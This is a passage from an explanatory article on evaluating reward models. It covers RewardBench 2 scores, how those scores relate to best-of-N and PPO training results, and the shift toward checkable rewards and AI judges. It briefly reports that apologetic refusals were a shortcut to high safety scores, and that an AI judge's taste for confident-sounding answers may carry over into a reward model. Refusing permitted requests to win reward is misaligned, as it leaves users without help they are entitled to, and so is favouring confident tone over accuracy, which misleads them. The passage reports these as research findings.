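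The table shows some of the published scores from 2025. Skywork is an ordinary reward model with 8 billion parameters, and the other three are language models that act as judges.

| Model | Precise instructions | Facts | Maths | Equally good answers | Staying on topic | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 66.3 | 84.6 | 77.6 | 81.2 | 98.4 | 96.7 | 84.1 |
| LMUnit (72 billion parameters) | 54.4 | 87.2 | 72.7 | 90.1 | 96.8 | 91.3 | 82.1 |
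| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.9 | 75.5 | 89.8 | 81.1 | 80.5 | 88.1 | 79.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 41.9 | 82.7 | 74.9 | 83.7 | 86.2 | 89.5 | 76.5 |

All four did worst on precise instructions that a short program can check perfectly, such as answering without the letter u. *UNMASK* found that apologetic refusals were a shortcut in the safety part of the test, which may partly explain the high safety scores.

Malik and colleagues also trained reward models and found that a second pass over the comparisons sometimes helped, although developers had usually stopped after one to prevent memorization. The starting model made a difference too. Reward models based on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 were better at maths than ones based on a 70-billion-parameter Llama, which fits Qwen's own strength at maths.

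RewardBench 2 also tested whether its scores predict how well a reward model chooses among finished answers. Each of 113 reward models picked the best of 16 answers to questions from seven other benchmarks. The average quality of the chosen answers had a correlation of 0.87 with the model's RewardBench 2 score, which makes the score a good guide for this use.

A reward model's score was much less useful for predicting the results of reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used PPO to train the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 with 17 different reward models. Before PPO, the policy averaged 54.1 across nine benchmarks, while a version trained with DPO on the same preference data averaged 60.3. Very poor reward models led to worse policies, but reward models with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 all led to policies about as good as the DPO version. Similarly, Ivison and colleagues had found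 that a much larger reward model barely improved their policy overall.

Some of the highest-scoring reward models gave some of the worst results when used to train a policy. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy started from different models, even if both came from the same version of Llama. It also dropped when the reward model was trained on different kinds of prompts than the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a good reward model's recipe to their own model instead of downloading the top-ranked reward model.

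Other tests have tried to predict the trained policy's performance directly. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), which introduced the PPE test, reports a correlation of 0.77 between its measurements and performance after RLHF. That figure may not hold for other training setups, because Malik and colleagues found that other benchmarks had the same weakness as their own when the reward model and the policy had different origins.

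The problem is harder when the standard of quality differs from user to user. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual preferences. Its ranking of reward models correlated at 0.26 with their ranking in best-of-N sampling and at 0.37 with their ranking after PPO. Two older data sets adapted for the same purpose had lower correlations, between 0.03 and 0.14. The published values are consistent with a ranking of only six reward models, and even a correlation of 0.37 could easily be chance with so few models.

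### What checkable rewards have replaced

One could conclude from these recipes that checkable rewards have displaced preference learning. R1-Zero learned to solve competition problems without any preference comparisons. R1 used learned preferences for only 400 steps, and using them for longer would have risked overoptimization. Olmo 3 finishes with reinforcement learning on checkable rewards, and its DPO stage is partly meant to prepare the model for that.

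The number of steps is a poor measure of a training stage's importance. Most people don't ask chatbots to solve competition problems. More than half of the requests from OpenAI's customers in 2022 were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and on open-ended requests R1-Zero was by far the weakest of DeepSeek's models. Guo and colleagues write that reliable rewards are difficult to construct for tasks such as writing, and that reinforcement learning on such tasks remains an open problem. For these tasks, they relied on supervised examples and a few hundred steps with a reward model.

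Supervised examples can greatly improve a model's answers to open-ended requests. After stage 1, which used only supervised examples, the model scored 50.1 percent on AlpacaEval, compared with 24.7 percent for R1-Zero. This weakens the claim that preferences are indispensable for such requests, although the largest later gain came in the stage that used preferences.

Much depends on how many tasks can be made checkable. Rubrics and written assessments are attempts to make more tasks checkable by turning a vague judgment into something closer to marking an exam. But the two examples above learned from comparisons what deserves a good mark, so they are better described as new forms of preference learning than as replacements for it.

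The clearer change is in who makes the comparisons. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged all 66,000 pairs behind R1's helpfulness reward, and half of the 250,000 Olmo 3 pairs described above had no judge. People still chose the instructions, wrote or checked some of the examples and voted on the finished models. But if DeepSeek-V3 tends to prefer answers that sound confident, R1's reward model will probably learn to prefer them too, and its training comparisons include no human judgments that could counter this preference.
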